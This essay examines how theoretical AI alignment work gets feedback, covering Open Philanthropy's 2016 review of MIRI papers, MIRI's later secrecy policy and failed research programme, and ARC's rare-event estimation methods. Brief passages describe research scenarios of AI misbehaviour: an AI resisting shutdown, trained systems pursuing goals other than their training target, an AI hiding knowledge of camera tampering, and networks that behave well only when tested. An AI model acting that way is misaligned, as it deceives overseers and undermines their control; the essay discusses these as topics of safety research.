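Open Philanthropy looked for all of these kinds of feedback when it considered funding MIRI in 2016. MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured newer staff, to show what an additional researcher might contribute. All five belonged to agent foundations:

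- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, used HOL, a logic in which computers can check proofs. It concerned software that installs a new version of itself only after proving the new version safe. The new version then has to do the same for its own successor. Gödel showed that a logical system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar got round this for any number of generations chosen in advance, by assuming that enough very large infinite sets exist.
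- "Optimal Predictors" was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy.
- "Inductive Coherence" made probabilities respect the logical relationships between statements.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" made probabilities follow observed patterns, even when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays.
- Logical induction combined the aims of those last two papers, but MIRI had not yet written it up.

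The four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were external reviewers. Open Philanthropy asked the external reviewers mainly about the quality of the reasoning, its novelty and its difficulty, and asked the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more of them would reduce the risks from AI. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

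They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research they might fund. Reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though the HOL paper was the notable exception.

### What the reviewers could judge

The reviewers were most useful on correctness, which they could check without sharing MIRI's views about AI. One outsider found several problems in the proof of the main theorem of "Asymptotic Convergence". For example, the proof assumed, without showing it, that a sequence of random quantities formed a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before. The reviewer suspected that the argument could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, acknowledged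 that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor wrote up the missing steps, and MIRI added them to the paper.

The same reviewer asked why MIRI had not used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that an example in the paper already showed why that method fails. In that example, a single coin toss fixes a long run of outcomes, all heads or all tails, and nobody sees any of them until the run is over. After a long run of heads, the method puts nearly all its weight on a forecaster who always says heads, but that forecaster has no advantage on the next toss. The reviewer had thus caught a real weakness and, in the same review, apparently overlooked an answer already in the paper.

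Experts disagreed much more about difficulty. In Open Philanthropy's collection, this reviewer estimated that a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher with the right background could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and would need a month or two to write up a correct argument. Another outsider thought any competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. One of the two cited a 2013 paper that allowed unbounded delays under certain conditions, while the other knew of no earlier paper that considered such delays. The HOL paper was plainly harder. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

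Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' impression by comparing all the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The comparison covered only the five results, but it sounds damning for MIRI, which had a budget of about $2 million a year. The advisers thought the word "unsupervised" was particularly important, because a supervised student would have achieved substantially more in the same time. A good supervisor warns students about problems that are already solved or not worth solving. The advisers may therefore have thought that MIRI's researchers were short of feedback as well as results.

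### Disagreement about relevance

An adviser who reviewed the HOL paper called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". The adviser expected advanced AI to use logic when convenient and rules of thumb otherwise, so this problem of self-reference would probably not arise. Even an AI that reasoned by proving theorems could manage with a large fixed number of checks. Soares replied that he did not expect practical AI to be based on logic either, but that logic was the best tool available for studying a system that reasons about itself. He argued that if the ideal form of such reasoning fails, a rule of thumb that approximates it will probably fail too.

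The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" objected that its guarantee covered only what a system would eventually believe. The system might be certain of something false today, as long as more computing time would correct it. The adviser thought a system that missed many patterns could be safer if it knew how uncertain to be. The adviser's example of better research was a recent improvement to Q-learning, a common training method that makes an AI too optimistic about its situation. Researchers had understood the fault, corrected it and improved the performance of real systems. Soares agreed that this work was valuable but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI.

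He traced most of the disagreement to two of his beliefs: that it would be much harder to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI came first. None of the five results could settle either question, even with perfect proofs. Ten years later, the second belief looks weaker. MIRI's theory did not divert companies from deep learning, and half of the 20 years in the advisers' warning about deep learning have passed.

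Experiments could have provided better evidence about relevance, at least for the HOL paper. Its outside reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet applied their method to any self-updating program, and encouraged them to build one that other software developers would find useful. Soares accepted the criticism. Kumar was already leading a follow-up project, but progress was slow because HOL needed further development. The reviewer's feedback was useful because it gave the researchers a specific next step and a way to find out whether their approach worked.

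Pace was harder to assess. Reviewers could compare MIRI with other researchers, but nobody knew how much work the agenda would need. A research group can help by setting a target in advance. In 2015 Soares set what he called a "very ambitious" target for MIRI, which was to develop by 2020 a version of AIXI (a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power) for agents that are part of the world they reason about. In 2018 *Embedded Agency* still described the basic difficulty as unsolved. Missing a target doesn't show that a theory is wrong, but it gives a funder better evidence about pace than an outside reviewer's impression of five papers.

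### A verdict that MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Soares gave Open Philanthropy rough odds on whether outside reviewers would call each paper good, bad or "meh". He warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outsider was much impressed |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Of little significance, with weaknesses in the proofs |
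| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive work that few people could do |

He was broadly right, except about the HOL paper. MIRI also predicted that, whether or not the work had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss it.

If that is true, a poor review provides very little evidence. Suppose a donor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made real progress, and that reviewers are unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 90% of the time if it hasn't. A poor review then lowers the donor's estimate only to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.45), or about 47%, while a good review raises it to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67%. On these numbers, donors should mostly ignore poor reviews of MIRI and pay close attention to the rare good ones.

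Specific criticisms are still useful when a poor review was expected. The proof of "Asymptotic Convergence", for example, had gaps either way. A group that expects criticism whatever it achieves may easily ignore the criticisms that are correct, so it needs to decide beforehand what would change its mind.

Soares would have been very surprised if an adviser had understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, had understood "Inductive Coherence", and had still concluded that the paper was not relevant to the question. None of the advisers whose reviews Open Philanthropy published quite did this. The adviser who criticised "Inductive Coherence" thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged it, and the one who reviewed "Asymptotic Convergence" was not entirely sure which obstacles to safe AI MIRI had in mind.

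In comments that Soares published alongside his own, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that difficulty was a poor sign of value. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, which might take three paragraphs to explain and would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem. His example was Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for "utility indifference", an attempt to design an AI that does not care whether people switch it off. The proposal failed completely, but it turned a joke about the danger of holding an AI's off switch into a problem that others could try to solve.

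Yudkowsky may be right that good ideas will look simple, but many bad ideas do too. Other researchers can help tell them apart by trying an idea on their own problems, because its inventor cannot easily fake the result.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 even though it was unconvinced that the research was valuable. It knew its assessment could be wrong, and if the agenda was better than it looked, few other funders would support it. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about making AI safe, and Open Philanthropy wanted some people in the field to study how standard approaches could go wrong. Some MIRI staff were starting work on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy thought it might judge more favourably. The grant also recognised MIRI's early writing on alignment and compensated its senior staff for the time they had spent on Open Philanthropy's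 review of the research.

In Manso's model, a funder with better information than the researcher should share its judgement without punishing bad results. Open Philanthropy came fairly close to this when it published a frank assessment of MIRI and still gave it a grant, although MIRI received less money because of the verdict. MIRI could learn much more from the reviews than from the size of the grant, because Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year and chose a figure that would signal its overall attitude.

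In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI earlier than it had expected to, largely because a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The researcher was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and had impressed at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The review also gave Open Philanthropy new information about MIRI's best result, which the outside reviewers in 2016 had not seen.

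Relying on one enthusiast is risky. If each of ten experts has an independent 10% chance of loving a worthless result, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. Open Philanthropy reduced the risk by setting a high standard for the reviewer. It also concluded only that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable, which one well-informed admirer can make more believable without convincing anyone else. Open Philanthropy would not generally have made such a large grant for this reason alone, but by then it had also made several other grants in the field and worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI.

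The review mainly addressed Open Philanthropy's doubts about the technical quality of MIRI's research. Praise from a machine learning expert is stronger evidence that the research is technically good than that AI developers will need a theory of logical uncertainty.

### Whether outsiders can judge

The reviewers of 2016 found the gaps in the proof, so outsiders could judge some of MIRI's unusual research. MIRI's supporters could still argue that outsiders are unable to judge such research in general. The best evidence for this is that Dewey, who already knew the alignment field well, spent about 100 hours on the agenda and still did not find the case for it convincing. But Soares later took some of the blame, admitting that he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process and that a summary Dewey wrote midway had revealed many misunderstandings. A clearer explanation might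 have persuaded Dewey or let him reject the agenda with more confidence.

Researchers also disagree about much more conventional work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a judge with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and tests whether the judge picks the one in each pair that an experienced safety researcher preferred. Other experienced researchers would match that choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

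The 77% figure makes researchers look more consistent than they were. Baig and colleagues had ten of them score AI-written proposals alone, discuss the scores with a partner, and then revise them. Before the discussions, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards they matched 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only where a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built the test from these confident judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which removed most of the close comparisons.

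They also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can usually fix such problems. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how future AI would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Soares had disagreed with Open Philanthropy's advisers about much the same things.

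The comparison with MIRI is imperfect because these researchers had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it, and every proposal was for empirical research. Nobody carried out the projects to test the researchers' preferences, so an unpopular proposal could have been the better one. But theory is probably no easier to judge, since an experiment at least produces a result people can argue about. In the earlier two-period example, stopping projects by coin toss was worse than never checking them. A funder should be similarly reluctant to end a theory programme because of one hurried opinion about its relevance.

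### Feedback when AI can prove theorems

Correctness is becoming much easier to check. AI models can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that has helped solve long-open mathematical problems and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics test. A theorist with such a model could probably have found the gaps in "Asymptotic Convergence" before anyone else read it.

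Funders will also learn less about a researcher from the difficulty of the work. In 2016 a funder who doubted the relevance of the HOL paper could still see that it took rare skill. If a model can produce a comparable proof in an afternoon, the funder has to look instead at why the researcher chose that question and those definitions.

Models are much less reliable at making such choices. Fable 5's 60% was only just better than chance, and Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model they tested from chance. This was partly because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. In a discussion of *TASTE*, its creators reported that Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs written for different questions, so its judgement may improve quickly. But *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a newer model,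 GPT-6.2 Astra, as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted.

Better scores might not help heterodox research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) introduces a test in which models read the literature up to 2025 and write research proposals. The proposals score higher the more closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. A heterodox proposal would score badly by definition, whether or not it was right. In blinded reviews, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that no human paper resembled, which suggests that most of these were simply weak. Even so, a model trained to predict a community's next papers would be an inexpensive and constant source of pressure to conform.

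AI could provide better feedback on relevance by testing ideas directly. *rTaste* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents read a new paper and propose small, inexpensive experiments to show whether a direction deserves more investment. The agents were less good at judging their own proposals, but an experiment can be informative even if its designer misjudged it. In agent foundations, a theorist who had defined a trustworthy agent could ask a model to find an agent that meets the definition but still does something harmful. One example would show that the definition was wrong, and the theorist could correct it without waiting for a funder or referee. If the model found nothing, the theorist would still not know whether the definition described any AI system a company was likely to build.

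## Whether secure funding shielded MIRI from criticism

In November 2018, about a year after its first large multi-year grant and a surge in cryptocurrency donations, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. This meant that outside critics could not check the proofs of those results for gaps. The timing could give the impression that MIRI stopped listening to critics once it no longer needed to impress them.

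The claim that secure funding shielded MIRI from criticism could mean that the funding allowed MIRI to withdraw from outside criticism, that MIRI withdrew because of the funding, or that withdrawing damaged its research. There is good evidence that the funding made withdrawal possible, mixed evidence that it was the reason, and little evidence about how much the research suffered.

### The research that MIRI kept private

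The private work centred on a programme that MIRI began in 2017, based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a huge number of values in the network, changing each one slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. The trained network may work very well, but nobody chose the individual values, and it is hard to tell from them what the network is doing.

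Nate Soares, who wrote the 2018 announcement with several colleagues, feared that a system trained with ordinary machine learning could pursue something other than its training target. He compared the training to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but produced people who use birth control. MIRI wanted an equally general way to build capable systems, but one that people could understand and direct from the start. MIRI did not try to make this method as fast or efficient as ordinary machine learning, which left open why a company in a hurry would use it.

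The programme involved much more coding than MIRI's earlier theoretical work. Staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language that catches many mistakes before a program runs, and Soares told potential recruits that they would get clear feedback such as "did my code type-check?" But code that type-checks can still be useless for alignment, as can a correct theorem.

Soares judged MIRI's research by how far it produced "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which puzzled the best mathematicians of 1700 but can now be discussed clearly by a student who has learned the subject. Deconfusion is a sensible goal for an immature science, but outsiders have difficulty assessing progress toward it. Soares acknowledged that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments rather than demonstrations.

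### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Under the new policy, which it called "nondisclosed-by-default", MIRI kept results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent AI research group to stop publishing all its findings openly.

One reason was that MIRI thought it had little time before AI became dangerous, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time away from research. Soares compared the work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced these to a few equations, and most scientists could wait for those. Soares also doubted that outsiders had gained much from MIRI's existing papers, since he kept meeting readers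 who had misunderstood their purpose.

He also feared helping companies build more powerful AI, and used two examples to explain why the risk was hard to judge. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, so the square root of 2 might be stored as "between 1.41 and 1.42". This exposes rounding errors without making any calculation faster, so a similar insight about alignment would be safe to publish. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell which example its own insights would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

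Soares thought MIRI's research could be useless to outsiders and still too dangerous to show them, because an idea with no present use could become dangerous once somebody developed it. He conceded that this risk mattered less if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's theory would then have little time to influence how companies built it. Deep learning has since advanced very quickly without MIRI's help, so the danger was probably smaller than he feared.

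Soares also thought that secrecy helped people think. Some researchers had been avoiding whole lines of thought in case they led somewhere dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. But MIRI later suggested that much of the energy at small research retreats comes from their being new and short, so secrecy may be only part of the explanation.

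### The costs that MIRI expected

Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, work with people outside MIRI, get useful scientific feedback and persuade donors that the work deserved support. MIRI planned to reduce the recruiting problem with workshops and internships. It did not expect to reduce most of the other problems, including the loss of feedback, but still thought its research would go faster overall.

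Readers were divided when Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. One thought the policy was sensible for a group that needed to concentrate, but very bad for building a research field. Another pointed out that future recruits would have less to learn from. A student planning a dissertation on a related subject worried about spending years rediscovering things MIRI already knew.

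Another reader recommended several independent teams, because one team may overlook a fatal flaw that another would notice. The reader cited a NASA practice in which three teams write the same software separately and the versions then vote on each decision. This protects a spacecraft only if the teams make different mistakes. MIRI had chosen its researchers partly for their similar taste in problems, so they may well have made the same mistakes.

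Secrecy also ended a useful check on MIRI's judgement. Scott Garrabrant had been predicting how much public progress MIRI would make in each area of agent foundations and then scoring the results. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much of the work it would disclose. It could have published predictions and scores for the private work without revealing what it had found, although outsiders could not have checked the scores.

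### How money made secrecy easier

MIRI itself said that money had made a difference. Soares said MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of its expected drawbacks. By 2018 the policy seemed workable, partly because funding had become less of a constraint and partly because outreach no longer seemed to be MIRI's particular strength. MIRI's "significant financial success" had also allowed it to pursue new research alongside the old. Soares told potential recruits that they could follow the ideas they found most compelling without worrying about grant proposals.

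MIRI could also afford to lose some donations. Its secrecy policy discouraged some of the people who gave to its year-end fundraisers, but Open Philanthropy's growing grants more than made up the difference. An institute that depended on those fundraisers would have had to reconsider the policy or cut its staff.

Secure funding also made it easier for MIRI to avoid conversations. A MIRI staff member later recalled that the institute had mostly disappeared from outside discussion between 2018 and 2020. Many leaders in effective altruism, a movement that supplies much of the money for AI safety, were eager to compare views, but MIRI turned them down so it could do research. It could hardly have refused if it had needed their money then.

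Money also discouraged criticism in ways other than secrecy. A researcher MIRI had supported said years later that they had mostly felt uncomfortable criticising it while it was paying them, though MIRI had never pressured them to keep quiet. They thought MIRI had made important progress but had become something of an echo chamber and neglected relevant work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. Very few people understood agent foundations well enough to criticise it in detail, and MIRI employed or funded several of them.

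### Why money was not the whole reason

MIRI's fear of spreading dangerous ideas predated its financial security. It checked logical induction for dangers before publishing it in 2016, when it had only about 14 months of runway. Fallenstein began the forerunner of the new research programme around 2015, and MIRI turned to the programme early in 2017, months before the large grant and the cryptocurrency boom.

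Secure funding does not usually make scientists secretive. The Howard Hughes investigators published more papers after their appointment and presented their work to one another every year. MIRI withdrew because its leaders had unusual beliefs about the dangers of publishing. Money probably influenced when and how far they acted on those beliefs, since they said the costs had held them back before.

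The withdrawal was also only partial. MIRI published *Embedded Agency* in the same autumn as the new policy. In 2019 its researchers and several outside collaborators released "Risks from Learned Optimization", about how a trained system might acquire goals that differ from its training target. The public work that MIRI highlighted in 2020 included a paper by one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, comparing eleven proposals for building safe AI, most of them popular elsewhere in the field. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel also published infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis being considered may be wrong.

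Anybody could criticise the published work, but MIRI warned that it was unrepresentative of the research as a whole. Most of the research remained private, including much of the work outside the 2017 programme. A critic who found an error in infra-Bayesianism, for example, would have learned nothing about the software that MIRI's engineers were writing.

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of long conversations in which Yudkowsky, Soares and others debated researchers including Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo about how hard alignment would be and how suddenly AI might advance. An institute that simply wanted to avoid criticism would not have published them. But the conversations appeared about a year after MIRI had dropped the programme as its main effort, and they concerned MIRI's general outlook more than its private designs.

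One researcher in the debate complained that hardly anyone outside MIRI's core thought it impossible to align AI built with ordinary machine learning, and that even some of MIRI's own staff disagreed. MIRI's leaders therefore knew that most of the field rejected the premise of the 2017 programme. They had heard much the same from Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016. But because the work was secret, outsiders could not criticise the designs or the code.

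### The verdict of December 2020

When MIRI announced the policy in 2018, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". A few months later, MIRI said the programme was making steady and significant progress, though much more slowly than it wanted, partly because of ordinary software difficulties. At the end of 2019 it again reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

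The announcement by MIRI's leaders that the work had failed is the strongest evidence that MIRI could still recognise failure when its funding was secure. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year and saw no need for a fundraiser, so it could have carried on and told the public very little. Some of the staff left, while others tried to rescue the work or started different experiments.

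The way MIRI reached this decision is less reassuring. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many of its researchers moved to quieter places, where they lived and worked together. MIRI reported that this shortened feedback cycles and led to more experiments on the most important questions and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the move away from the 2017 programme. Feedback from inside the institute was therefore enough to end the programme, but it seems to have become fast enough only in the third or fourth year. If the researchers had worked this way from the beginning, they might have stopped sooner.

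Soon after the policy began, a supporter worried about relying on MIRI for five years and then learning that its staff had doubted the research for most of that time. MIRI's yearly updates did give some warning, and the bad news came after two years. But a donor who read of "steady progress" at the end of 2019 could not have known how close the programme was to failure.

### Would critics have helped?

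The answer depends on why the programme failed. Soares did not know, but he thought the cause might have been poor implementation, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. If implementation was the problem, experienced outside engineers might have rescued the project, so more feedback could have made it last longer. If the theory was flawed, a good critic might have found the flaw in the first year. If the subject was too hard, critics could only have told MIRI what it already knew, that the subject looked hard.

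Some readers offered technical criticism based on the announcement alone. In the discussion that Bensinger started, Charlie Steiner doubted that any alternative to neural networks could avoid their complexity, because a system that recognises cats has to be complicated whatever it is made of. He suggested that a designer could perhaps divide the complexity into reusable pieces small enough for a person to understand. Another reader thought MIRI was confusing two meanings of "optimization": finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, and changing the world to suit an agent's preferences. MIRI may have had good answers to both criticisms, but nobody outside MIRI can compare those answers with what it built.

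More openness would not have guaranteed a greater amount of specific criticism. One observer argued that few people had checked MIRI's work even when it was public. Those who did engage, such as Christiano, mostly said they did not see why the research would succeed, which gave MIRI's researchers little to correct. Reviewers did find gaps in a proof, but only because Open Philanthropy, a funder, had asked them to look.

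MIRI could also have sought criticism without publishing. In 2016 it let Christiano and Daniel Dewey review logical induction in confidence, and two or three trusted outsiders could have reviewed the 2017 programme on the same terms. This would have provided much of the benefit of an independent opinion with only a small risk of leaks. Whether anyone outside MIRI did so is not public.

Ending the programme earlier could have saved a good deal of money. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020. If half of that went to the programme, stopping a year sooner would have saved about $3.85 million, slightly more than MIRI spent in all of 2018. It would also have freed scarce researchers for other work. But MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about the alternatives they knew of, so they might not have used the extra year any better.

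Because MIRI has not published the designs, outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, or whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from people who might have done harm with it. Another group could also spend years repeating the same failure. But Soares still had some hope for the theory, which gave MIRI a reason to keep it private, since an approach that failed for one group might still teach another how to build more powerful AI.

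### A later project from the inside

The most detailed public account of how this secrecy affected researchers concerns a later project. In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023), Kwa describes a year on a small team that began in September 2022. The team hoped to understand how an AI's abilities might suddenly outgrow its alignment, and later studied idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Its members usually worked on a problem for a few days to a few months, decided it was intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it.

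Soares advised the team for about four hours a day in one week out of six. He kept most of his detailed ideas from the researchers because he thought those ideas could help people build more capable AI. They needed his approval to share what he did tell them with anyone outside the group, which caused trouble because the project was meant to help them absorb his way of thinking. Before sharing an idea of their own, they would have had to work out how much of it came from his, so they tended to share nothing.

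Near the end of the project, Kwa's team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI employee. He pointed out so many problems with the research and its purpose that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for it to expect easy discoveries. This is direct evidence that secrecy can delay useful criticism, though Shlegeris was not a typical outsider because he already knew MIRI's thinking.

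Kwa concluded that the team had been overcautious. He suggested that a group in this position could work in public until it began to get impressive results, and only then work in private. This would protect a gradual discovery better than a sudden one, but he thought a sudden breakthrough was unlikely.

Besides secrecy, Kwa blamed the team's problems on its inexperience, a lack of concrete problems to work on, and difficulty communicating with Soares, who became visibly distressed when he thought people had misunderstood him. Kwa found that this discouraged disagreement. However, he did not think the team would have done better without Soares, who had warned that he would have limited time for mentoring. A colleague who joined in May 2023 objected to the generally negative impression Kwa's account gave.

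*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* mentions past employees who had to build one part of a system without knowing what it was for, and Abram Demski thought secrecy had slowed his research considerably. One defender of the secrecy rules replied that Soares and Yudkowsky could not explain why an idea was dangerous without giving it away, so people had to decide whether to trust the two men based on their public writing. But this defender had also heard that the rules nearly paralysed some researchers.

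### The dispute over MIRI's outputs

MIRI held no public fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025, so for six years it did not have to make its case to small donors. When it next held one, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of its outputs and budgets for the previous several years. The reader suggested that even for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could give the hours worked, the general type of project and whether it was continuing.

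Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered in the discussion of MIRI's appeal that secrecy was not the main reason MIRI had no complete list. He wrote that MIRI wanted to be free to try many strange projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, predictable product should give it less money. The reader replied that other organisations with unusual and changing projects still explained which had worked, which had failed and what they had cost.

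Sabien then said he personally considered the agent-foundations team a clear success, along with MIRI's 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. He called a large research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced "(essentially) nothing". These dates do not quite match the 2017 programme, so he may have meant its final stage or something that followed it. He could offer outsiders little help in predicting how future projects would turn out.

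He did say that MIRI's estimates of its chances of success seemed quite accurate. Donors could check this if MIRI published each estimate and whether the project succeeded, which wouldn't require describing any secret work. The list would have to be long to be informative, though. If MIRI gave ten projects a 10% chance each and those estimates were accurate, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten failed.

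MIRI was well short of its two-year reserve target at the time and was asking the public for $6 million, so its reluctance to provide a full account did not come from having all the money it wanted. Even without a list, MIRI counted 195 new donors among the roughly 350 who gave. The large gifts of early 2026 then spared it a year of further fundraising.

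## How ARC and Timaeus tested their theoretical work

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a goal that outsiders can check with a computer, whereas MIRI's donors had to take much of its research on trust. In 2026, ARC offered at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements on its methods. Timaeus also studies quantities that researchers can measure in a real model. If any work in alignment theory can have both lasting support and outside checks, these two groups are a likely place to find it.

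### Heuristic arguments

ARC wants to explain neural networks with heuristic arguments, which give good reasons for a conclusion without proving it. A famous example concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Around one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If the two numbers in a pair were unrelated, the chance that both were prime would be about one in 190. But if the first number is odd, so is the second, which makes it more likely to be prime. Allowing for this and similar connections raises the estimate to about one in 145. The same reasoning suggests that the pairs never run out, and mathematicians have long found it convincing even though it isn't a proof.

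A heuristic argument starts from the assumption that two things are unrelated, and the estimate is revised when someone points out a connection. ARC hopes a computer could build such arguments about a neural network while the network trains. The arguments might be as large as the network and no easier for a person to read, but another program could use them to predict what the network will do.

ARC took some years to find a good way to test this idea. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes an earlier problem in which an AI guards a bank by predicting what the bank's cameras will show. If a burglar tampers with a camera, the AI may predict normal footage even though it "knows" about the burglar. ARC wanted to make the AI report what it knew. The visitor thought the problem made philosophical sense but had trouble imagining experiments on current models.

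ARC had been working for at least three years when it changed its target. It also had an evaluations team, which worked independently of the theory team and later became a separate organisation, METR. METR's growth is therefore not evidence of support for the theory.

### Competing with random sampling

Running a model on many random inputs and counting how often it does something is the obvious way to estimate the rate, but it works badly for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, it takes a million runs on average to see it once, and there is a 37% chance that a million runs will show nothing. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 occurrences, or 100 million runs.

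Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an alarm that goes off only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of an alarm is then one in 10^18, so at a thousand runs a second it would take about 30 million years to see one. Somebody who knows how the alarm works can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs, or 50 minutes.

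ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every neural network, and calls this the "matching sampling principle". When the outputs from n random inputs are averaged, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by n. ARC believes that a method with a good enough explanation of the network could be at least as accurate in about the same computing time, without relying on samples. The explanation must be no longer than the network, up to a constant factor. ARC expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

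This makes progress much easier to judge, because anyone can run both methods on the same network with the same amount of compute and see which has the smaller error.

An explanation could score well by simply stating the answer, so ARC requires a single explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that guessing zero is already very accurate for a rare event. If the event has a probability of one in a million, that guess has a squared error of one in 10^12, and sampling needs about a million runs just to equal it. A low error is therefore impressive only if it is lower than the error from guessing zero.

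ARC also has no exact definition of a method that does not rely on samples, which it calls "mechanistic", so it explains the idea with examples. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is zero. If a researcher tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method would give only about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of zero for the rest until there is a reason to change it. This is a sensible precaution with a network that may behave well only when people are testing it, though it seems perverse for one that behaves the same way at all times.

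### Where ARC has succeeded and failed

ARC's methods have worked best on random, untrained networks. The main method calculates how the averages, spreads and correlations of the inputs change with each layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that it is more efficient than sampling when the layers are very wide. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple kind of neural network.) But the method breaks down as the number of layers grows.

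Training makes the problem much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network for this task has 10 parameters, or adjustable values, and handles lists of two numbers. ARC's researchers used a handful of calculations to work out that it makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists. Discovering this by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

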